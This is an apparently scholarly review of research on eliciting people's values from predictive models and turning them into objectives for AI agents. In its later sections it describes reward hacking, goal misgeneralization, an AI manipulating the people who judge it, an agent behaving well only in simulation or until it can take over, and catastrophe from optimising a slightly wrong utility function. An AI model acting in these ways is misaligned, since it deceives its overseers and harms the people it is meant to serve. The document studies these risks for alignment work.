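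Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues ran the published code on Alpaca after confirming with the code's developers that their settings matched. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the method had labelled all 256 examples. Someone using the method in practice would have no correct labels for judging when to stop.

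They also found that much simpler techniques worked nearly as well on some of the same datasets. On Alpaca, a single example with a *random* label brought the model within one percentage point of its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. This suggests that the model could already predict which response raters would prefer, and that the example helped mostly by showing the format of the task. Correct labels mattered more for the mathematics problems, where accuracy was about 68% with correct labels and about 61% with random ones.

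### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a test that ICM should fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and defined that one as better. They asked the model only which poem was better, so it could not learn that the sun mattered. ICM did no better than random guessing. They concluded that the method can elicit only concepts that are already *salient* to the model, meaning concepts that stand out in how it represents the data.

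This is a problem for Marks's plan, because one person's wants are often more like a fondness for poems about the sun than like helpfulness. Ines turned down a better-paid job to stay near her brother, but a search for the most coherent idea of a "better job" would probably return the better-paid one.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Llama model had no evidence about the taste for sun poems, while a predictor trained on five years of Ines's choices might represent her tastes very clearly. The search would still have to distinguish her tastes from other ways of labelling the same choices, since "what Ines prefers", "what most people would prefer" and "what Ines's friends would recommend" could each give a consistent and predictable set of labels.

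### Moral judgements without moral labels

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral questions in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They tested four language models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on 2,024 items from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million everyday moral judgements. One item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. ICM agreed with the human labels at least 81% of the time for every model, which matched or beat versions of the models fine-tuned on human labels.

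They also used ETHICS, with 1,024 items for each of four kinds of moral question. A commonsense item might ask whether it was clearly wrong to feed a neighbour's dog expired meat. The utilitarian items are the comparisons of pleasantness that Freire and colleagues used. In one, someone plays hide-and-seek with a younger brother, who either giggles whenever he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. The table shows the accuracy of two models before and after ICM.

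| Model | Commonsense: before (%) | Commonsense: ICM (%) | Utilitarian: before (%) | Utilitarian: ICM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 86 | 52 | 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 67 | 96 | 49 | 60 |

Llama 3.1 70B did better on the utilitarian items, rising from 76% to 82%, but they were still the hardest kind for every model. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of weighing trade-offs and adding up consequences for different people. The items may also be closer calls, since many people would hesitate between the giggling and the nap. A utility function depends much more on comparisons of outcomes than on verdicts about whether an act was clearly wrong, so ICM was weakest on the questions that matter most for Marks's second step.

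Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the models for social bias. They asked about 38 human rights for 213 groups of people, and counted an error whenever a model failed to affirm a right. The models made errors on 11.97% of statements before ICM and on 4.1% with it. But some of these "errors" may be accurate. For example, a model would be marked wrong for denying that people from North Korea have the right to leave their own country. The models made far fewer errors when the statements said that people *should* have a right, so part of the original error rate may come from confusing what is with what ought to be.

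### When something else is more salient

The benchmarks for unsupervised elicitation may also have been too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that these benchmarks usually contain nothing more salient than the right answer, have about as many true claims as false ones, and include only questions with a definite answer. They tested a range of methods, including CCS, on datasets they built without these advantages. In place of ICM they used *bootstrapping*, which needs less compute and uses a model's answers from one round as its examples in the next. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that its labels were about as accurate as ICM's.

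Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution, and added a salient distraction: a statement that a professor favoured one of the answers, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient distraction to the model.

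They then used real political statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and for whether it leaned left or right. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods still gave answers that matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. Similarly, on comments from news sites, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

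A model that predicts Ines would also have to represent other people's opinions. Her messages contain her mother's views on her job and her friends' views on her flat, and the model needs those views to predict how her mother and friends will reply. An unsupervised search for what is good for Ines could easily find what her mother thinks is good for her instead.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics problems with political claims about questions that have no agreed answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling scores to the political claims. The researchers measured this by the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics. This share would be near 100% for an ideal method and 50% for one that scored both kinds of claim the same way. Every method that used no labels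 for the task itself stayed below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well.

The same team's summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), explains some of these failures. Some methods had only learned to tell mathematics from politics, and bootstrapping classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This matters for values because the company would have to ask many questions that reasonable people answer differently. A reporter trained this way could give a confident answer that reflected only the political leaning of its training text.

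Rare cases were also hard to detect. Canavan and colleagues tested whether methods could distinguish harmless sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on data that was at least 99% harmless. No unsupervised method got an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained with labels on an unrelated easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the smaller one. If Ines usually does what she wants, the cases where she doesn't will also be rare in the data.

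The team tried two remedies. One combined the scores of many probes, in the hope that some had found the right concept. The other added labelled examples of an easy task to steer the method away from irrelevant concepts. Some combinations of PCA probes recovered accuracy instead of political leaning on the fact-checking data, but they failed on the news comments. No method worked reliably on all the tests. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people turn to unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

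### What the labels record

Even a method that overcame all these problems and agreed with every moral label would only be matching human judgements. Norm Bank records what its participants thought and isn't meant as a standard of right and wrong. The ETHICS labels are also human judgements, which often required four out of five raters to agree, and ambiguous scenarios were discarded. A human simulator, which reports what a rater would say, would get a perfect score on either benchmark. High accuracy therefore shows that a network contains information about moral *judgements*, as one would expect after training on text full of them, but not that it also represents anyone's values or that the method has found them.

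The difference matters when people's judgements about what is good for someone don't match what that person wants. Discarding the scenarios that divide raters removes many of the cases in which the two could differ. A larger benchmark of the same kind would also lack many of these cases. More capable models would probably score higher, but they would also be better at predicting raters.

Looking inside the network has not yet resolved this. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) studied how 14 models complete phrases such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". They focused on *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from earlier words, and found ten in each model that strongly affected whether the next word was one like "justified" or one like "wrong". They then tested those heads on 227 pairs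 of phrases, which had been checked by five annotators who did not know the study's purpose. Some pairs differed morally, others in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence, and others only in how good a thing or situation was.

The ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on other pairs involving a norm, with a ratio of 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not. On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing the heads reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable behaviour by 37 to 39%, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. So a network can do well on a moral benchmark by using general machinery for judging things good or bad. Liga and colleagues also looked for "moral" features, patterns in the activations that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones. These features responded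 mostly to the word "morally" and much less to what the phrase was about.

Marks's plan arguably needs general machinery for evaluation, since people want many things that have nothing to do with morality. But these heads help the model choose the word a writer would use to judge an action. The experiment doesn't connect them to what any particular person wants, and a model could use the same heads to predict how Ines's mother would describe her job.

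### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate wants from judgements, researchers need cases where the two differ, and they need to know the wants without asking a rater. Data from real people can't meet both needs. Centaur, for example, learned from people's choices, but nobody has a list of what those people wanted.

Researchers could use simulated people, write a reward function for each one and, as Shah and colleagues did with their biased demonstrators, add systematic mistakes. They could also have each simulated person say what they want, sometimes wrongly, and have simulated raters give their opinions. They would then train a predictor on the actions, statements and ratings without showing it the reward functions. Two kinds of test case, based here on Ines, would be enough to distinguish the main possibilities.

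| Case | What the researchers made her want | What she does | What she and the raters say she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her alarm rings at six | To run | Sleeps | To run |
| She has a free week | Not to write | Avoids writing | To write her novel |

A probe for what she will do gets the alarm case wrong, and a probe for what people will say gets the novel case wrong. Only a probe for what she wants gets both right. If 98% of the test cases were ordinary, 1% were like the alarm case and 1% were like the novel case, the first two probes would each score 99% and appear to succeed.

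The researchers should run this in two stages. They could first train a probe on all kinds of cases, using the true reward functions as labels, to see whether the predictor represents wants in a form a probe can read. If it does, they could train new probes on ordinary cases only, which is closer to the company's situation of having trustworthy labels only for easy questions. Testing these probes on difficult cases would show which of the three things they had learned to read. After both stages, the researchers could change the activations along the direction a probe had found. If the direction represents a want, the predicted person should act differently even in situations the probe never saw.

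Even a good result would not show that real people's wants take the form of a reward function. The simulated people would have a reward function because someone wrote one for them, so the experiment would show only that a predictor can find wants that already exist in that form.

### The nearest attempts

Researchers have done similar experiments with beliefs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2024 that used stories in which a character believes something false. Probes on two language models could read the character's belief and what was actually true separately. The readings of the belief were less reliable than the readings of what was true, and changed with irrelevant details of wording. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), the same short text gives an object one colour in reality and another in a character's mind,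 and the researchers ask for each in turn. Someone could adapt this design by writing texts in which a person wants one thing and everyone around them thinks they want another.

The clearest evidence that a predictor can learn goals from behaviour comes from Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*. They trained networks to predict the movements of agents that visited coloured locations in a particular order. The data contained no goals or rewards, and the agents did not always move optimally. In a grid world, a simple probe could still identify which location an agent was heading for, and its confidence rose as the agent's movements provided more evidence. The researchers also trained small additions to the network, one for each goal, that adjusted its activations. Switching these on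 in the right order made the network itself complete longer courses than any in its training data.

The correct answers came from the simulation, so no rater's opinion could have influenced them. But the agents erred only at random, with no lasting tendency to head for one place while wanting to reach another. They also never said anything about their goals. The experiment supports the view that predictors form something like a goal variable, but it didn't test whether that variable would represent what an agent wants or only where it is heading.

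In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs, values and actions in a language model that had to find a key and a door in a small maze. They read its beliefs about its position with probes and inferred its values from its moves with inverse reinforcement learning. In three cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before the model had reasoned about the situation and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Because these values were inferred from the model's behaviour and an assumption about noise, they can't serve as an independent check on its values.

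*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the experiment with simulated people. The researchers repeatedly offered the language model Gemma-3-27B two tasks, recorded which one it chose to do, and computed a utility for each task from these choices. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations, so the probe's labels came from the model's choices rather than from raters' judgements. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87.

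Next they instructed the model to play various characters, including an evil one who prefers harmful tasks. The probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones for the default assistant, but 1.15 points above them for the evil character. A probe that had learned to detect ordinary approval should have kept scoring harmless tasks higher. A comparison probe that used a separate model's embeddings of the same conversations did not show the reversal. Changing one sentence in a character's ten-sentence biography, for example to say that the character loves or hates talks about AI, also changed the probe's scores. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the task that matched the new sentence had the largest score change of the 50 tasks.

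This is good evidence that a network can represent what a character favours separately from what most people would approve of, but weaker evidence that a probe can read those preferences accurately. The probe's predictions correlated with the evil character's own utilities at only 0.243, though assuming that the character shared the assistant's preferences would have given −0.146. On a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap between harmless and harmful tasks narrowed for the evil character but did not reverse. The probe also barely transferred between that model's default assistant and a version fine-tuned to be a sadist.

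Gilg and colleagues also wrote each character's preferences into its instructions, and they measured what the character favoured by what it chose. No character had a reason to choose one task while wanting another. The experiment therefore covers something like the novel case, where other people's opinions differ from what the person favours, but not the alarm case, where the person's own choice is the mistake.

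## Turning elicited answers into an objective for an AI

Suppose a company gets past all these difficulties and has a reporter that gives true answers about whatever its predictor represents. It still has to turn those answers into an objective that ranks the futures an AI acting for Ines could bring about. The company could ask how modelled people would rate those futures, or read a whole utility function out of the predictor. It could also ask only factual questions and let values enter through people's choices about whom to trust.

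### Ratings from modelled people

The simplest approach is to use the predictor as a stand-in for the people it models and ask it how good they would rate each future. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, worked out a version of this several years before ARC posed ELK. He did not expect people to manage to write down their own values. In experiments he cites, men chose which of two women's photographs they preferred, and researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other one. Many of the men then explained why they had chosen the photograph they had actually rejected. Hibbard therefore wanted ratings of particular futures, far more than a real person could give.

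His design has two stages. First, a system learns a model of the world by watching people deal with one another and with AI assistants, but takes no actions itself. Each assistant talks to only one person, so that no assistant learns enough about society to manipulate it. An acting system then takes over the finished model and considers possible histories *h*. For each history, it asks the model of a person *d* to rate her recent experience from 0 to 1. The model is probabilistic, so this conversation could go in many ways. The system averages the ratings *wₖ* over the possible conversations *k*, weighted by their probabilities, and then averages over the set of people *D*:

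$$u_d(h) = \frac{\sum_k P(k \mid h)\, w_k}{\sum_k P(k \mid h)} \qquad\qquad U(h) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} u_d(h)$$

Hibbard's method needs only the modelled people's replies, so nobody has to find a value component in the model. Hibbard points out that designers don't know how to explain human behaviour by examining such a model.

He also saw that the acting system could raise its score by changing the people. If it operated on Ines's brain so that everything delighted her, the future Ines would give that history a 1. To prevent this, he has the present Ines do the rating. The system connects two copies of the model, one at the present and one at the end of the imagined history. The modelled Ines of today explores the future through an interactive simulation before rating it. She would presumably rate a future with the brain surgery close to 0.

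The choice between futures can also depend on how the system combines people's ratings. Suppose one future gets ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 from three people, and another gets 0.6 from each. The first future has the higher average, 0.63 to 0.60. Hibbard considers using the lowest rating instead, following the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off. The second future would then win by 0.6 to 0.1. He settles on a compromise in which raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one. If the system averaged square roots, for example, the second future would win by 0.77 to 0.74. A dead person's rating counts as zero, because a system that dropped the dead from the average could improve its score by letting dissatisfied people die.

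The scheme's weakness is that a rating is one more piece of behaviour. The modelled Ines gives the number that the real Ines would give, mistakes included, so she is a self-report simulator with a numerical scale. If she believes that a herbal tea cures her brother's migraines, she will rate a future with plenty of that tea too highly. Hibbard expects averaging over many people to filter out individual inconsistencies. It would remove random ones, but not errors that most people share. The simulation also shows Ines only a short period at the end of the history. If a thief swapped a diamond for a good fake, she would miss it as easily as the SmartVault's owner would. A truthful reporter could tell her about the theft, but she would still have to decide how much it mattered.

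### Reading out a complete utility function

Marks's three-step plan is meant to avoid this weakness by extracting what Ines wants instead of what she would say. The extracted function then has to score every future the agent might consider, including ones no one has thought about.

Researchers have already read a kind of reward function out of language models. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a 2026 survey, describes a proof that any model trained to predict the next word contains one. The proof runs the formula for noisy choice backwards. If a writer picks words with probabilities proportional to *e*^*Q*, the network's raw scores for possible next words can serve as *Q*, the value of each choice. Subtracting the value of the position that follows leaves the reward for the word itself:

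$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$$

The formula computes reward quickly, but the proof assumes that the training text comes from near-optimal experts. This may be tolerable for a collection of good essays, but Ines makes many mistakes. She nearly always sleeps through her alarm, so if the company applied the formula to a predictor of her mornings, it would wrongly conclude that she places a high value on oversleeping.

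Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tried optimising a simpler reward of this kind. They fine-tuned a language model on good writing, then trained it further by rewarding each word with the logarithm of the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it. The score on one benchmark of long-form writing rose from 83.1 to 84.5. But choosing the most likely word always earns the most reward at each step, and the model's writing became more formulaic, with less variety and less meaningful content. Wang and colleagues call this *triviality bias*. They reduced it by adding a bonus for words to which the fine-tuned model gave a higher probability than the original model did, and the score rose to 86.3.

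The same thing could happen with people. An agent rewarded for how probable Ines's behaviour is could earn a high reward by keeping her life predictable. She would make the same journeys, go to the same shops and spend the same Fridays with her brother, and the objective would not count this as a loss.

### Factual questions and a chain of delegates

Christiano and colleagues propose an objective for which the reporter answers only narrow questions, such as whether the woman on camera is really Ines and whether she has eaten. It never has to report what anyone wants, because people supply the values by choosing, one after another, whom to trust with the decision. This is a form of *indirect normativity*, which defines an AI's goal by a procedure for working out what is good instead of by a description of what is good.

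Suppose Ines's AI is considering many possible actions, each leading to its own possible future. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Ines looks at the people she might become over the next 24 hours under the different actions. With the reporter's help, she finds out what happened to each of them and picks the one whose decisions she would trust most.
2. That person picks a successor in the same way. She does not exist yet, so the AI has to predict whom she would pick.
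3. The successor picks another, and so on for a very long time.
4. The AI takes the action that, according to its predictions, the last delegate would like best.

Ines will usually delegate to a near-future version of herself, but she may choose someone else if she is about to die or thinks another person would decide more wisely. In the report's example, one future self ate dinner after the AI locked the door, while another, whose door stayed unlocked, missed a meal. Someone choosing between them would lean towards the one who ate, without trying to work out the long-run effects of locking doors.

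A chain of two delegates shows how this works. Suppose that on Monday evening the AI can either invest Ines's savings in a company whose business she doesn't understand or leave the money alone.

| Who decides | Options | What the reporter adds | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines on Monday | Tuesday's Ines if the AI invests, or if it does not | If it invests, she cannot pay for dinner on Tuesday. Otherwise she eats and sleeps well. | The Ines who ate |
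| That Tuesday's Ines, as predicted | Wednesday's Ines after a day with an accountant, or after a day with a salesman | The company is paying the salesman to persuade her. | The Ines who saw the accountant |
| That Wednesday's Ines, as predicted | Investing on Monday, or not | The company's accounts are genuine. | Investing |

The AI therefore invests. Monday's Ines could not have judged the investment, but she could judge which of two women was in a better state to take the next step. The missed dinner affected whom she trusted but had no direct effect on the action, so in this simple version she still goes hungry on Tuesday. Christiano and colleagues say that in a realistic version each delegate would also help decide what should happen in the world, so her dinner would count directly.

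People could also use AI to help with the comparisons. For example, two AI systems could debate which delegate is better, and each would have to support its predictions with the reporter's answers. Since nobody can be sure what an action will lead to, people would be choosing among probability distributions over delegates, and it is not obvious how to combine the views of all the delegates in a distribution.

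If Ines delegates the decision about her alarm on Sunday evening, she might well trust the Monday self who got up and ran more than the one who slept. The AI would then favour running, without needing a theory of her mistakes. But if the chain of delegation started at six in the morning, a half-asleep Ines might trust the self who stayed in bed. Somebody has to decide when Ines is fit to choose a delegate, and that decision is a normative assumption like those needed to infer her values from behaviour.

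### What the scheme takes for granted

Christiano and colleagues offer the definition to show why answers to narrow questions might be enough, and they state what else would have to be true. They say they don't mean the definition to be fully precise, or even necessarily desirable.

This approach works only if keeping people safe and reasonably happy is fairly easy while the AI carries out complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open. People must also be content with an AI that looks after the basics and otherwise waits until they have worked out what they want. The AI must be able to do simple reasoning about what people want and will say, and the people in the chain must be basically reasonable.

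If all this holds, the AI needs to know little about the far future. It can predict that Ines's thousandth successor will be unhappy if she has no power to act on her conclusions, even though it can't predict what she will think about art or alien life. So it can protect her, gather resources on her behalf and let her decide later how to use them. Christiano and colleagues think that an AI seeking power for itself would face much the same difficulty as one working out a long chain of delegates, since it would have to plan for resources to pass through many future copies of itself.

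The assumption about safety seems the most doubtful. For a long time, an AI that gathers influence for people who have not yet made up their minds would look much like one that gathers it for itself. Its owners would have to rely on the reporter to tell the difference. The plan also assumes that an AI can compete for influence without doing anything that most people would already object to, but human competition sometimes involves such acts.

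The incoherence of human values, which ARC's report explicitly leaves aside, could also cause trouble. Suppose that in the city, Ines would rather trust the self who moves to the coast. On the coast, she would rather trust the self who moves to the mountains, and in the mountains, the self who returns to the city. The chain then goes in a circle and never settles. Running it for longer changes which Ines comes last, and so perhaps what the AI does.

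### Small errors over many steps

Small mistakes can add up over a chain with thousands of links. If each daily choice had a 1 in 1,000 chance of handing the decision to someone whose judgement was permanently spoiled, the chain would have about a 69% chance of avoiding this for a year and less than a 3% chance of avoiding it for ten.

Christiano and colleagues accept the risk but deny that AI creates it. People make choices every day that affect who they will be tomorrow, and their hope of eventually reaching good conclusions already depends on what the report calls a "bucket brigade", in which each self passes things on to the next. Under the scheme, people who want to change slowly and carefully could do so just as they do now. They could also build new tools or hand some decisions to machines. If many generations of such people cannot work out what is good, there is probably not much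 hope that anyone can.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks ordinary human growth is safe enough, but living through a chain differs from having an AI predict it in two ways. First, friends, books and bad experiences correct many mistakes in ordinary life, so few are permanent. The predicted chain keeps those corrections only if the AI predicts them. Second, ordinary people become one of a few possible selves, whereas Ines picks her favourite from all the futures the AI is considering. If some candidates seem trustworthy only because something has gone wrong with them, a wide search is more likely to find one. Christiano and colleagues mention this danger, which they call adverse selection, in a footnote, and suggest that people could delegate to a spread of candidates instead of a single favourite.

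### Manipulation that nobody can notice

Some changes to a person give the reporter nothing to report. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. He shows Ines a carefully chosen ten-second advertisement. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her life to making them. Neither she nor anyone watching her sees anything wrong during those five years. If the AI judges its actions by her final opinion, it should help her make paperclips.

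Narrow elicitation cannot catch this because it separates causes that people understand from everything else, which it treats as chance. The reporter can answer whether Ines is alive and whether the messages come from her. But if people cannot understand how an advertisement affected her, the reporter cannot distinguish one that happened to have that effect from one that somebody chose for it. A more ambitious reporter might be able to answer whether she was under an influence she would reject, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that the methods in their report could produce such a reporter.

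They suggest using the fact that such manipulation is rare unless someone works at it. Suppose Ines could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements that evening and beforehand would not have cared which, but only the one the marketer picked leads her to love paperclips. If the AI averages the opinions of all 1,000 possible versions of Ines, a world full of paperclips gets a score of about 0.001 instead of 1, even if nobody understands the trick or knows there was one.

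To do this, the AI must be able to answer questions about what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently, which is harder than comparing its own options. An AI that can protect Ines at all must already reason about what the marketer could do, but Christiano and colleagues say that eliciting those answers may require more than ELK, and they leave this as a possible open problem.

The AI might also manipulate people itself, since it could find persuading future people that it has served them well much easier than earning money for them in a competitive economy. The proposed defence is to have people from one possible future evaluate another, so that the AI can't raise a future's score by manipulating the people who live in it. Hibbard's remedy for brain surgery also relies on outside evaluators, but his live in the present. Evaluators from another future have had longer to think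 than today's people, but they may also want different things from the people whose lives they are judging.

### When most conditions are bad for people

Averaging over equally acceptable worlds has its own weakness, which Christiano and colleagues illustrate with air. People can breathe many different atmospheres without immediate trouble, but suppose nearly all of them damage people's judgement, too slowly for an observer to see when things went wrong. Out of 1,000 atmospheres that seem equally good to Ines, she might stay sane in ten. The average would then mostly reflect what the other 990 versions of her came to believe, and the AI would conclude that something unusual had harmed the ten sane ones.

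An unusual outcome may come from a condition that corrupted someone's thinking or from one she needed in order to think well, and its frequency alone doesn't show which. A wise teacher whom Ines meets in only one future in 1,000 would influence the average as little as the paperclip advertisement.

Christiano and colleagues reply that the average should be a presumption that arguments can overturn. A good argument would be that one set of conditions is the safest because it is the closest to those in which people have always lived, which favours ordinary air. They don't want the AI to favour whatever would happen if it did nothing, since that may include the marketer's advertisement. They also regard drifting in strange conditions as a general problem of rapid technological change, which people would face with or without a misaligned AI. They think slow and cautious change could largely avoid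 this problem because no opponent is trying to exploit it.

This seems reasonable for air. It is less helpful for schooling, medicine or long life, where past conditions were often bad for people's judgement and departing from them has been an improvement. Telling an improvement from a corruption requires a view of what good judgement is, and factual questions about the world will not provide one.

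### An agent that learns the wrong goal

The company still has to get an AI to pursue whichever objective it chooses. Marks's critic used the CoinRun experiment to point out that an agent trained on a correct utility function may learn to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran that experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged monsters and obstacles skillfully but no longer pursued the right goal. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

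In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not settled whether the goal was the shape or the colour. Similarly, an agent that learned to help Ines while her brother lived a short train ride away might have learned to arrange train journeys, and might go on arranging them after he moves in next door.

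Marks proposed never ending the training, which could correct such an agent, though he added that the agent may do dangerous things while it explores. Continued training would not stop an agent that behaves well until it is strong enough to take over.

Other work on this problem gives Marks some support, at least for agents that are not deceptive. *Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 paper that repeats the experiment, reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them everywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training agents on the levels where they fall furthest short of the best possible score, instead of training them for average performance. Levels with misplaced coins then count heavily even if they are too few to affect the average much. In theory this prevents agents from learning the wrong goal.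 In simple grid worlds, existing versions made the problem less common but did not eliminate it.

In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent received no reward in the new levels. It inferred two possible meanings of its earlier reward, and a human could choose between them by picking one of two pictures. Marks's plan would have the advantage that the extracted utility function could make that choice without a human, and could also score as many varied training situations as the company wanted to simulate. The company would still have to think of the variations that matter, and an agent that could recognise a simulation might behave well only in simulation.

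The company could also search directly through possible plans without training an agent, as the SmartVault does, and carry out the plan with the highest utility. Christiano and colleagues note that a more realistic system would use learned shortcuts to guide the search, which brings back some of the same problem. A thorough search also makes any error in the utility function more dangerous.

### Searching hard with a slightly wrong utility function

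A learned utility function can be right almost everywhere and still lead a powerful optimiser to very bad outcomes. If *u* is what Ines really wants and *r̂* is the extracted version, the error is *ε* = *r̂* − *u*. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, an optimiser searches for high values of *r̂*, so it tends to end up where *ε* is large and positive, even if the error is small on average.

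Suppose the extracted utility function scores 9,999 of every 10,000 plans correctly and gives the remaining one a higher score than any good plan. In that plan, the AI sends Ines cheerful messages in her brother's name so that she never learns he is ill. An AI that looks at 100 plans chosen at random has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan. With the same utility function, an AI that looks at 100,000 is almost certain to find one and will then choose it.

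Reward models, the networks that companies train on human preferences to score an AI's output, have this problem in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model in training learned to exploit this and kept apologising until the training collapsed. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a less obvious case, in which a robot optimised against a learned visual reward completed more tasks but also handled the wrong object more often. The reward model distinguished success from failure well overall, which hid the flaw. A company that checked only whether Ines's life was improving on average might miss a similar failure.

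Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a learned reward can support. They measure optimisation by *K*, the KL divergence, which says how far the optimised system's choices have moved from those it would have made anyway. If *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

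$$\Delta \;\leq\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *σ* is the spread of true rewards among the options and *p* is the share of options that are relevant to a given request. The proof assumes that true rewards are independent and follow a bell curve. Up to a point, harder optimisation allows a larger gain. Beyond that point, the comparisons do not contain enough information about which options are best, and further optimisation risks exploiting the reward's errors.

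The limit set by the data rises very slowly. If all options were relevant, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 3.8*σ* and 300,000 would allow at most 5.2*σ*, so 500 times as much data would raise the limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of true human preferences. They trained much smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest true reward reached grew in line with the square root of log *M*, as the theory predicts.

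It isn't clear what would count as *M* for a utility function extracted from a predictor. Such a function would draw on far more data than a typical reward model, so Marks could reasonably hope for smaller errors. But most of that data would be about ordinary life, and a powerful AI would be searching among futures that are nothing like ordinary life.

Correcting the function while it is being optimised helps somewhat. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reviews work in which researchers kept retraining the reward model on new human feedback. This slowed the decline in true quality, but each round helped less than the one before. The survey also cites reward models that reason before scoring. They judged fixed examples better than simpler models did, but this advantage shrank, and often reversed, once another model was optimising against them. The company should therefore test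 an extracted utility function by letting something optimise it, as well as checking its answers.

Delegation has the same problem, because the last delegate's opinion is a prediction. An AI that searches for actions she would approve of may find actions for which the prediction is too favourable. Christiano and colleagues explicitly set aside this kind of failure and milder forms of optimisation that might avoid it.

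In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions an AI pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe once it is capable enough. Under the same conditions, simple or even random behaviour is safe, so the danger comes from competence. Limiting the AI's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. An objective that people keep revising, as Hibbard recommends for a changing humanity, is not fixed, though a capable AI could do great harm between revisions. Limits on capability would be harder to combine with delegation, because an AI meant to protect people's influence against unaligned rivals has to be about as capable as those rivals.
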